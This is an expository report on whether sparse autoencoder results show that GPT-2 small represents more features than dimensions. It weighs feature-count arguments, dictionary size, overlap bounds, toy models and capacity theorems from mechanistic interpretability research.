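# Do sparse autoencoder features show that language models such as GPT-2 use superposition?

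## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A layer of a neural network holds information as a list of numbers. Superposition is the hypothesis that the layer can represent more separate properties of its input than the list has entries, because the properties share entries in overlapping patterns. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. It would explain why single units inside language models are so hard to interpret, and why a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first, can produce thousands of interpretable units from a layer with a few hundred dimensions. Many researchers read that success as evidence for superposition, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

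### GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 language models that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but its weights are public and it costs little to run, so it has become a standard test subject. It has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

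The model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds another vector of the same length for the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Every layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP works on each position separately. It reads the residual stream after a rescaling step, computes 3,072 intermediate numbers, and adds a vector of 768 numbers to the stream.

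The 3,072 intermediate units are the layer's neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the activation of a neuron as σ(w·x + b). Here x is the rescaled residual stream, w is the neuron's own list of 768 weights, b is a constant, and σ is the GELU function, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers.

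The dimensions of the residual stream are not neurons as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) defines the term. The paper reserves "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out, usually by applying a function such as σ to each coordinate separately. The architecture does not single out the coordinates of a word embedding, the vector that stands for a token. One could apply an invertible linear map to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would compute the same outputs, but the individual coordinates would mean something different.

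The numbers at one site in the network, for one token, form an activation vector, and the number of entries in that vector is the site's width. A claim that GPT-2 small represents "more features than dimensions" is only meaningful for a specific site, because widths differ. Two thousand features could not each have a separate dimension in the residual stream, but they could in the wider hidden layer of an MLP.

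### Features as directions

An activation vector is an arrow in a space with one axis per entry. Each axis is a direction in that space, and so is every slanted line between the axes. On the usual view, a model represents a property by assigning it a direction, and the property's strength is how far the activation vector extends in that direction. In a classic example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", which suggests that gender and royalty have their own directions.

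Written out, the view is that an activation vector x is approximately a weighted sum:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d·w_d

Each w is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's value on the current token, and d is the number of features. A feature might be "this text is in French", with a value near zero on English text. The model may need a long nonlinear computation to detect that a text is French, but only the last step, from feature values to vector, has to be linear.

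This is the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition presupposes it for the features in question, but it need not hold for every concept in a model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses days of the week and months of the year, which some language models arrange in a circle within a plane. Researchers dispute whether such a circle is one curved feature or several straight ones that lie close together.

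In discussions of superposition, a feature is a property that the model itself represents. This definition is imprecise, and Elhage and colleagues found it hard to produce a satisfactory one. They considered three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early. Toy models avoid this difficulty because the experimenter writes the features into the data, but nobody has a list of GPT-2's features.

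### Two conditions, and a count

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. The directions must overlap: every feature in the set has at least one other whose direction is not perpendicular to its own. And the values must be recoverable: a single readout, meaning a map from the activation vector back to feature values, estimates every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy by

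R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate) / (variance of the feature)

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the readout does no better than always guessing the feature's average. A feature passes if its R² is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance the researcher fixes beforehand. The readout may be linear or nonlinear.

Overlap causes errors in reading features. If two features in a plane have directions of length one at an angle of 60 degrees, measuring the activation vector along the direction of feature 1 gives f₁ + ½f₂. The ½f₂ term is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions.

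In this example, a better readout removes the interference. If two arrows in a plane don't lie along the same line, a linear map can always separate them and recover both values exactly. The pair therefore meets both conditions, even though representing two features in two dimensions saves no space.

The strong claim about superposition also requires more features than dimensions. With three features in a plane, some overlap is unavoidable, since a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. No linear readout can recover three independently varying values from two numbers. Work on toy models has shown that a nonlinear readout can approximately recover them when the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs.

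The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so 769 features with directions of their own would force some overlap, but their values would not necessarily be recoverable. For example, a plane can contain a thousand different directions, but two numbers are generally not enough to recover a thousand values. Shi and colleagues combine the requirements into one quantity, the packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features that one readout recovers to the stated accuracy, divided by the width. A packing degree above 1 is superposition in the strong sense. The packing degree depends on the type of readout, the tolerance and the distribution of the data, so it means little unless these are also reported.

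### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would produce neurons like this, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a layer with two neurons and only two features can also have them if each feature activates both neurons.

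Suppose the layer represents two features, French text and computer code. French has the direction (1, 0) and moves only neuron 1, while code has the direction (0, 1) and moves only neuron 2. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes French to (0.71, 0.71) and code to (−0.71, 0.71). French text then raises both neurons, while code raises neuron 2 and lowers neuron 1. Each neuron now responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. The layer still doesn't use superposition, because the two directions remain perpendicular. The features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers both values exactly.

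Trained networks might end up in this state for several reasons. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests that training may stop at a solution that works well enough and happens to mix features across neurons.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity when they tried to build models without superposition. They forced activations to be sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one active neuron at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A simple example shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the data has four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts the right token for that quarter of the data and splits its probability evenly among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or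 about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training on next-token prediction favors the polysemantic neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie along unknown directions that don't line up with single neurons, reading neurons one by one will not find them. Standard methods such as principal component analysis look for such directions but return at most as many as the activation vector has dimensions, so they cannot detect the strong form of superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn more directions than there are dimensions, and it rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them.

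In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder and a decoder do the work:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The input x is an activation vector, for instance the 768 numbers of GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 8. The matrix E has one row for each of the SAE's hidden units, which are called latents. The encoder subtracts an offset b from x, takes the inner product of the result with each row of E, and adds that row's constant from c. ReLU then sets every negative number to zero. The output is z, a long list of numbers, most of them zero. A latent is active on a token when its entry in z is above zero.

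The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by that latent's column of D and adds up the results. The column is the latent's dictionary direction, the vector that it contributes to the reconstruction x̂. The equation deliberately has the same form as the weighted sum of features above, in the hope that successful training will align dictionary directions with feature directions and latent values with feature values.

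Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, increases with latent activity, and the researcher chooses λ to set its weight relative to the error. The penalty is necessary because, with tens of thousands of latents and only 768 numbers to reconstruct, infinitely many combinations of latents would reproduce the same vector. The penalty selects among them by favoring combinations with few active latents.

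The penalty also pushes the values of active latents below what accurate reconstruction requires. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. This lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly and train on reconstruction error alone.

Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it is a fairly weak tool for this job. Stronger algorithms search for the best sparse combination over many steps, and might recover values that the language model itself cannot. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly recover whatever the SAE does. The argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that its proponents left it empirically untested.

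### Scores and dead latents

Researchers judge an SAE mainly on sparsity and fidelity. They measure sparsity with L0, the average number of latents active on one token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports two measures of fidelity. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation vector. The second is the rise in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations during computation. Researchers want a low L0 and a small rise in loss, but improving one usually worsens the other.

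How much of a model's performance an SAE appears to preserve depends on the baseline. Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE. The SAE preserved 98.2% of performance compared with setting the activations to zero, which wrecks the model. By the measure they preferred, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. These scores don't measure whether the latents match the model's features, because those features are unknown.

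An SAE can have far more latents than it uses. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents in large SAEs were dead when nothing was done to prevent it. They cut the share to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error.

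### Dictionary size, latents and features

Researchers choose the number of latents, or dictionary size, before training an SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) worked with eight SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. The largest has 128 latents per dimension of the residual stream, a ratio that follows from the chosen dictionary size.

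Better reconstruction alone does not justify using a larger dictionary. An SAE that spread infinitely many dictionary directions densely over the whole space would reveal no structure in the model, yet Gao and colleagues point out that it could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent per token.

This report distinguishes "latents", which are hidden units of the SAE, from "features", which belong to the language model. A latent is a candidate for a feature, and it may match one, capture part of one, merge several or correspond to none.

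Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a property the model represents and for a unit the autoencoder learns. Bricken and colleagues write of 4,096 features in a layer of 512 neurons, but 4,096 is the dictionary size they chose for that training run. Lieberum and colleagues note that earlier work used "feature" for both, and they call the learned units "latents" to avoid the ambiguity. Even so, in their introduction they count more than 30 million "learned features" across their collection of autoencoders, and caution that many of them probably overlap.

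## The argument from feature counts

The usual route from sparse autoencoders to superposition is a count. For one site in a model, it goes like this:

1. An SAE with more latents than the site has dimensions rebuilds the activation vectors accurately, using only a few active latents per token.
2. Most of the latents are interpretable, meaning that a person can describe what each one responds to.
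3. Each interpretable latent is a distinct feature of the model.
4. Therefore, the model represents more features at that site than the site has dimensions.

If a sparse autoencoder has more interpretable latents than the model's activations have dimensions, it follows that the model uses superposition. Researchers have measured, with varying care, how well autoencoders reconstruct activations and how interpretable the latents are. But they mostly assume that each interpretable latent is a distinct feature, and most of the uncertainty comes from that assumption.

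### The premises in GPT-2 small

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained one SAE on the residual stream at each of the model's 12 layers. Each SAE has 24,576 latents. On average, between 12 and 71 of them are active on a token, depending on the layer, and the reconstructions explain between 91% and 99% of the variance. When Bloom ran the model on reconstructed activations, its prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57. At the worst layer, the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token fell by about a quarter. A small number of latents can therefore reconstruct the activations fairly accurately, but the reconstructions lose some information the model uses.

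Raw losses are easier to interpret here than percentages of recovered performance, which depend on the baseline. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the loss with 4,096 latents, and 94.5% with 131,072, relative to setting the MLP activations to zero. A comment in the thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* shows how a high percentage can be misleading, using a hypothetical model with a loss of 2. Zeroing the model's whole residual stream raises the loss to 13, and an SAE brings it back to 3. The SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 lost units, or 91%, but the loss is still 50% higher than the original.

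There is less evidence that the latents in this set of SAEs are interpretable. Bloom spot-checked latents using automatically generated summaries and published a few examples. One latent at layer 2 responds to "President" and makes the first names of presidents more likely as the next word. Another at layer 5 responds to short stretches of text that give thanks or apologize. These examples don't show what fraction of the dictionary's latents are interpretable.

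However, the argument does not require most latents to be interpretable. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, so 769 distinct features would be enough, which is 3.1% of the dictionary. If nine out of ten latents were uninterpretable, the remaining 2,458 would still outnumber the dimensions three to one. Finding uninterpretable latents therefore does little to weaken the argument, and a critic has to dispute that the interpretable ones are distinct features.

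The number of latents may overstate the number of features the model uses, because a latent might reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use, or several latents might split one feature.

Bricken and colleagues answer the worry about unused patterns by pointing out that an SAE trains only on activations, so it has no information about how later parts of the model use them. If changing a latent nevertheless changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the latent's description, the fit must come from the model. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and looked for matching latents. The median correlation between a latent's activity and that of its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of one training run, although Bricken and colleagues note that a consistent side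 effect of the SAE method could also produce such matches.

Neither result shows that the latents represent distinct features. If the SAE used an average of 32 latents for each feature, its 24,576 latents would represent only 768 features, one for each dimension. One of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries has even more for a single word, with over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Latents can also represent combinations of a smaller set of features, and 40 features are enough to form 780 pairs.

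Even if the count is correct, it doesn't establish whether a readout can recover the features' values. An SAE's own latents can't be used to test this, because the encoder defines each latent's value by computing it from the activation vector, and so recovers it perfectly by definition. A test needs feature values from a source other than the SAE. Measuring the packing degree would also require such values, and Shi and colleagues found no measurement of it for any trained network they surveyed.

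### Counting like with like

"More features than neurons" and "more features than dimensions" are different claims, and 24,576 supports only some versions of them.

| Basis for comparison in GPT-2 small | Number | Latents in one SAE, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 768 | 32 |
| Neurons in one MLP layer | 3,072 | 8 |
| Neurons in all 12 MLP layers | 36,864 | 0.67 |

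Bloom's SAEs are trained on the residual stream, so the relevant comparison is with its 768 dimensions. A claim about the 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer requires an SAE trained on those neurons' activations, like the one Bricken and colleagues trained on the 512 neurons of their model. The dictionary is also smaller than the total number of neurons in GPT-2 small, so the feature count alone doesn't rule out that every feature in the residual stream has its own neuron somewhere in the network.

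The 12 SAEs have 294,912 latents in total, eight times the number of neurons in the model. But this total probably includes many features more than once, because a feature that an early layer writes to the residual stream can turn up in most of the later SAEs. Bloom suggested that other researchers look for redundant latents in neighboring layers.

Bloom chose the multiple of 32. Bloom's model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, explains that each SAE has about 25,000 latents because the team used an "expansion factor" of 32 on 768 dimensions. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page gives the exact figure for the layer 0 SAE, 24,576. An expansion factor of 64 would have given 49,152 latents without any change to GPT-2.

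The number of live latents depends on training, but the dictionary size also limits it. About 80% of latents were live at layer 0, or some 19,700, but from layer 6 onward all of them were live, so the dictionary size capped the count. The share of live latents also depends on the dictionary size. Bloom at first credited the low number of dead latents to "ghost gradients", an extra loss term meant to revive them, but later found an error in the code for that term. Part of the improvement had come from cutting the dictionary from about 50,000 latents to 25,000.

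Expectations about superposition also influence how many latents researchers give an SAE. Bricken and colleagues used more latents than neurons because they believed that the layer was probably in superposition. Some theoretical work on SAEs assumes superposition too. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Cui and colleagues adopt the superposition hypothesis to simulate how a network mixes its features. Such work can show how well an SAE performs if the hypothesis is true, but it does not test the hypothesis.

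### Overlap follows from dictionary size

Superposition implies that feature directions overlap. The dictionary directions of a large SAE also overlap, but this is not a second piece of evidence for superposition, because 24,576 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, whatever the language model does.

The minimum overlap follows from a short calculation, which Shi and colleagues give in general form. It starts with n unit vectors in an m-dimensional space and the n × n matrix of their inner products. Because the vectors have length one, each inner product is the cosine of the angle between two of them.

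- The diagonal entries are all 1, because each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues of the matrix therefore add up to n.
- At most m eigenvalues are above zero, because the directions lie in m dimensions.
- The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when m eigenvalues equal n/m each, which gives n²/m.
- Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the other n(n − 1) entries.

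The average squared cosine between different directions is therefore at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest cosine, ignoring its sign, cannot be below the square root of that average:

largest |cosine| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. With n = 24,576 and m = 768, the fraction comes to 31/24,575, and its square root is 0.0355.

The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a typical size of 1/√768, or 0.0361. This is less than 2% above the lowest typical size possible for a dictionary of 24,576 directions. Such a dictionary has about 302 million pairs of directions, so chance alone would produce a few cosines of around 0.2.

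Even if GPT-2 small had only 100 features at some layer, all on perpendicular directions, an SAE with 24,576 latents would still have overlapping dictionary directions there. Overlap well above the random level can reveal something about the dictionary. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar descriptions have similar directions. But this could mean either that the model gives related features similar directions or that the SAE has split one feature among many latents.

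### Success with and without superposition

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

odds after = odds before × P(success | superposition) / P(success | no superposition)

"Success" here means that a large SAE reconstructs the activations sparsely and that many of its latents are interpretable. Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks success has a 90% chance if the layer uses superposition. If success would have only a 10% chance without superposition, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the probability of superposition rises from 50% to 90%. If the chance without superposition is 60%, the ratio is 1.5, and the probability rises only to 60%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either likelihood for GPT-2 small, but they show how much the conclusion depends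 on the chance of success without superposition, which is discussed less.

Several kinds of network without superposition could produce interpretable latents. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes one case, in which a model has fewer features than dimensions and represents them along perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons. An SAE could find those directions and use its spare latents for combinations or variants of them. A model might also represent a quantity along a curve in a few dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe such a curve from a study of a counting task, where the SAE split it into separate latents. Each latent can have a clear description, so the number of interpretable latents can grow while the curve still occupies only a few dimensions.

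Other methods find interpretable directions without using more directions than dimensions. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data are as statistically independent as possible, and its standard form returns at most one direction per dimension. In *ICA Lens* (2026), Liu and Han found that ICA identified interpretable directions in language models and performed competitively with SAEs on probing tasks, which test whether one can read a known property from the activations. They also released a version for GPT-2 small, fitted to about 5.5 million tokens of text (*ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, 2026). The smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained also had no more latents than neurons, with 512 of each, and it already contained a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, and one for text in capital letters.

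These results mean that interpretable directions alone are poor evidence for superposition, because ICA finds them even though it can return no more directions than there are dimensions. The results do not count against superposition either, because if a layer had 10,000 features, ICA might pick out several hundred of them.

The large number of live latents is harder to explain without superposition. Many latents in an oversized dictionary can stay inactive. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yıldırım of a transformer that forecasts time series, in which large parts of an expanded dictionary stayed inactive and widening it changed performance by only 0.214% on average. Yıldırım concluded that this model did not need superposition to forecast well. In half of Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, by contrast, every latent was live. This is some evidence that GPT-2 small uses superposition,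 but the models, sites and training methods all differ, and an SAE might also fill its dictionary by subdividing a few hundred features.

An SAE might also fail on a model that does use superposition, because training might not find the features or the features might not be sparse enough for an SAE to separate. A failed SAE would therefore be weak evidence against superposition, just as a successful one is weaker evidence for it than it appears from the raw feature count.

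### Strong evidence, suggestive evidence or a useful description

Interpretability researchers disagree about how strongly these results support superposition. One participant on an online forum claimed that there is strong evidence for interesting features in superposition, mainly because of a comparison with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The top latents of an SAE are much easier to interpret than the top PCA components. This surprised the participant, who had expected PCA to do well on the most important features even if superposition was real.

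A critic replied that models were already likely to represent more things than they have dimensions, so SAEs add little evidence for this broad claim. The critic argued that nobody should have expected each neuron to do exactly one thing, and that a transformer with only one "thing" per dimension of its residual stream could hardly work as well as transformers do. The more specific picture from toy models, in which sparse features lie on nearly perpendicular directions, still lacked strong support in large models.

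The critic also questioned the comparison with PCA. An SAE breaks the activations into far more pieces than PCA does, so each piece is simpler but accounts for much less of what the model does. Someone with a fixed amount of time might explain more of the model by studying PCA components. The critic added that human-written explanations based on either method recover almost none of a model's performance, measured in training compute.

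In response, the first participant separated the claim that features are sparse from the claim that they outnumber the dimensions. The success of SAEs over PCA directly supports sparsity, but superposition requires the further argument that if a model has many useful sparse features and trains for long enough, it would be inefficient for those features not to share dimensions. The participant also conceded that people may find sparse categories easier to understand, in which case some of the advantage over PCA reflects how people think.

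This concession seems right, and it weakens the claim that the evidence is strong. A few hundred sparse features on perpendicular directions could also make SAEs look better than PCA. If several features vary by the same amount, PCA cannot distinguish their directions from mixtures of them, but a method that looks for sparsity can. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the activations have sparse structure, but only indirect evidence about the number of features.

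Bricken and colleagues' experiments made them more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis is true. They cited the number of interpretable latents, and the way a latent's activation seems to track the intensity of the property it represents or the model's confidence in that property. They added that most latents make sensible next tokens more likely, and that each also has small, apparently meaningless effects on many other tokens, which could be interference. They wrote that all of this is "what you would expect from superposition". Their case that superposition would produce these results is stronger than their case that the alternatives would not, because a latent that covers part of a feature could also track intensity and make sensible tokens more likely. The small effects on unrelated tokens are more specific evidence for superposition, although imperfect training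 might leave similar noise.

The same researchers declined to say whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Sharkey and colleagues raised a similar question in a 2025 list of open problems, and Shi and colleagues still class it as open. Even if a set of latents predicts a model's behavior well, a set of a different size might predict it equally well, and then neither size would be the number of features in the model.

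Bricken and colleagues suggested that on some versions of the superposition hypothesis, the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question. They gave the example of a continuous family of features, arranged along a curve or surface, which can be divided into a finite number of directions in more than one way. An SAE with more latents would divide such a family more finely, so the count would depend on the dictionary size.

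## What theory and toy models predict

Because researchers choose the features of a toy model, they can inspect its trained weights and see directly whether features share dimensions.

### A toy model with known features

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass many features through a narrow layer and rebuild them on the other side. Each input is a list f of d feature values. Every value is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers and then reconstructs it:

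h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of constants. Training minimizes the sum of the features' squared reconstruction errors, each multiplied by an importance that the experimenter sets. The baseline is the same network without the ReLU.

One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. At every level of sparsity, the baseline represented the five most important features and dropped the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was active on every input, but it represented more than five as the features became sparser. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and more complicated arrangements appeared as sparsity increased further.

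The ReLU makes the difference because it removes some of the interference. Suppose one feature is active and a second, inactive feature has a direction more than 90 degrees away. The second feature's readout is negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero, the correct value. A negative constant in b also removes small positive errors, though it shrinks the readouts of active features too. The remaining errors come mostly from inputs with several active features, and such inputs become rare as sparsity rises. In the baseline, nothing removes the interference, so representing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

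In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network represented two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity. At other levels of sparsity, groups of features formed triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly specific to their model, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

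Features also share dimensions in a model with a different loss, by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), which Shi and colleagues describe. In that model, sharing depends on the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. Features of medium importance share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is on for 5% of inputs and off for the rest has a kurtosis of about 18.

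### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition can be solved by hand. A layer with one dimension stores two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so its value is h = f₁ − f₂. The readout is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Readout | Correct? |
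|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | No |

The readout fails only when both features are active. Each feature then has a squared error of 1, so its mean squared error is p². Its variance is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

R² is about 0.99 at p = 0.01, about 0.95 at p = 0.05, and zero at p = 0.5.

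A linear readout does much worse. The variance of h is 2p(1 − p), and each feature contributes half of it, so the squared correlation between h and either feature is ½. The best linear readout therefore has an R² of 0.5, however sparse the features are. Someone who tested this layer with a linear probe (a linear readout fitted to labeled examples) might wrongly conclude that it represents both features poorly.

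The layer could instead use its one dimension for the first feature only and always output the average for the second. At p = 0.05, the total error would be p(1 − p), or 0.0475, compared with 2p², or 0.005, if the features shared the dimension. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one third. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, the solutions changed abruptly between dropping a feature and sharing the dimension.

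### How many features fit

When three features share a plane, sparsity determines whether their values can be recovered. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with color in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, then has the same position in the plane as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no readout can tell them apart. If colors may contain at most two of the three primaries, salmon is excluded and every remaining color has its own position.

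Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, extends this to large numbers of features. If at most k of d features are active on any input and the features have suitable directions, for example random ones, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover all the values exactly. Doubling the number of features therefore adds only an amount proportional to k to the required width. The readout searches all combinations of features that would produce the activation vector for the one with the smallest total activity.

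A neural network layer is unlikely to run such a search in one step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a single linear map can read every feature to within a fixed error ε, on every input with at most k active features, if the width is of order k² log d. They also proved that a width of order (k²/log k)·log(d/k) is necessary.

The sufficient width is large enough for random directions to have inner products below ε/k with one another. The readout for a feature is the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. At most k active features interfere, each by less than ε/k, so the total error stays below ε. For the necessary width, Garg and colleagues showed that in a narrower layer some readout must overlap with enough feature directions that k of them, active together, can push the error past ε. For on/off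 features, adding a constant and a ReLU to the readout does not change the order of the necessary width.

The factor k² comes from the worst case, in which all the interference shifts a reading the same way. If directions are random and the set of active features is fixed in advance, most of the interference cancels. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that a width of order k log d is then enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the toy model's ReLU readout. With suitable directions, it identifies the active features of most random inputs when up to about m/log d features are active, but it is guaranteed to do so for every input only up to about √m.

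Vompa's bound has explicit constants, so it can be applied to GPT-2 small. Suppose the model had 24,576 on/off features, one for each latent in Bloom's SAEs, with random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream. For up to 6 active features, but no more, the bound guarantees with 99% probability that every reading is within 0.5 of the true value. All of Bloom's SAEs average more than 6 active latents. With 71 active features, the highest of those averages, the typical interference on a reading would be √(71/768), or 0.30, and the largest interference among the 24,576 readings would usually exceed 1, the value of an active feature. GPT-2 could still have that many features if their directions were better than random, if it tolerated some errors, or if it read features over several steps. Vompa points out that transformers can read features in steps but a standard SAE encoder cannot,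 so an SAE might miss features that the model packs more densely.

A linear readout can also tell correctly whether a feature is on and still have a low R². Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the error of any linear readout. For independent features, it implies that the average R² cannot exceed m/d, which is about 0.03 for 24,576 features in 768 dimensions. This is compatible with the result of Garg and colleagues because rare features have very little variance. A feature that is on for one token in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001. An error of 0.1 on every token gives a squared error of 0.01, ten times the variance, so R² is far below zero. But a threshold at 0.5 would still classify every token correctly.

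In all these results, a mathematician chooses the directions. The results show that 768 dimensions have room for many more than 768 sparse features, so superposition is possible in GPT-2, but they don't show that training produced it. Finding that many properties are readable would not show this either, because *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that wide enough random networks already make many functions of their inputs readable.

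### Recovering values and identifying directions

The capacity results also assume that the feature directions are known, whereas an SAE has to find them from activation vectors. Accurate reconstruction is not enough to identify them. Suppose two features lie on perpendicular directions in a plane and their values independently follow the same normal distribution around zero. The activation vectors then form a round cloud, which any pair of perpendicular directions reconstructs perfectly. If the features are sparse instead, most of the nonzero activation vectors lie along two lines, one in each feature's direction.

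Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved a general version of this under three assumptions:

- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most k feature directions, with values that are never negative.
- No combination of up to 2k features comes close to canceling out.
- Every set of k features occurs together somewhere in the data, with enough variation in their values.

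Among dictionaries that meet the condition on canceling, the true directions then form the only one of that size and sparsity that fits the data exactly. None of these dictionaries can fit the data with fewer than k active latents per input, and any with fewer latents in total must use at least 2k of them on some inputs.

Peng and colleagues explain the result with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need "sidewalktree" plus a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient as long as the two sometimes appear apart.

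Real text is unlikely to contain every combination of k features. If two features always occur together, no method can separate them from activations alone. A milder problem arises when one feature implies another, as jazz implies music. If w₁ is the direction for music and w₂ the direction for jazz, then for any positive number λ

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = (f₁ + λf₂)w₁ + f₂(w₂ − λw₁)

Both sides give the same activation vector with the same number of active latents. The latents are also active on the same inputs, but the direction for jazz is different. An SAE could therefore detect jazz perfectly and still have the wrong direction for it.

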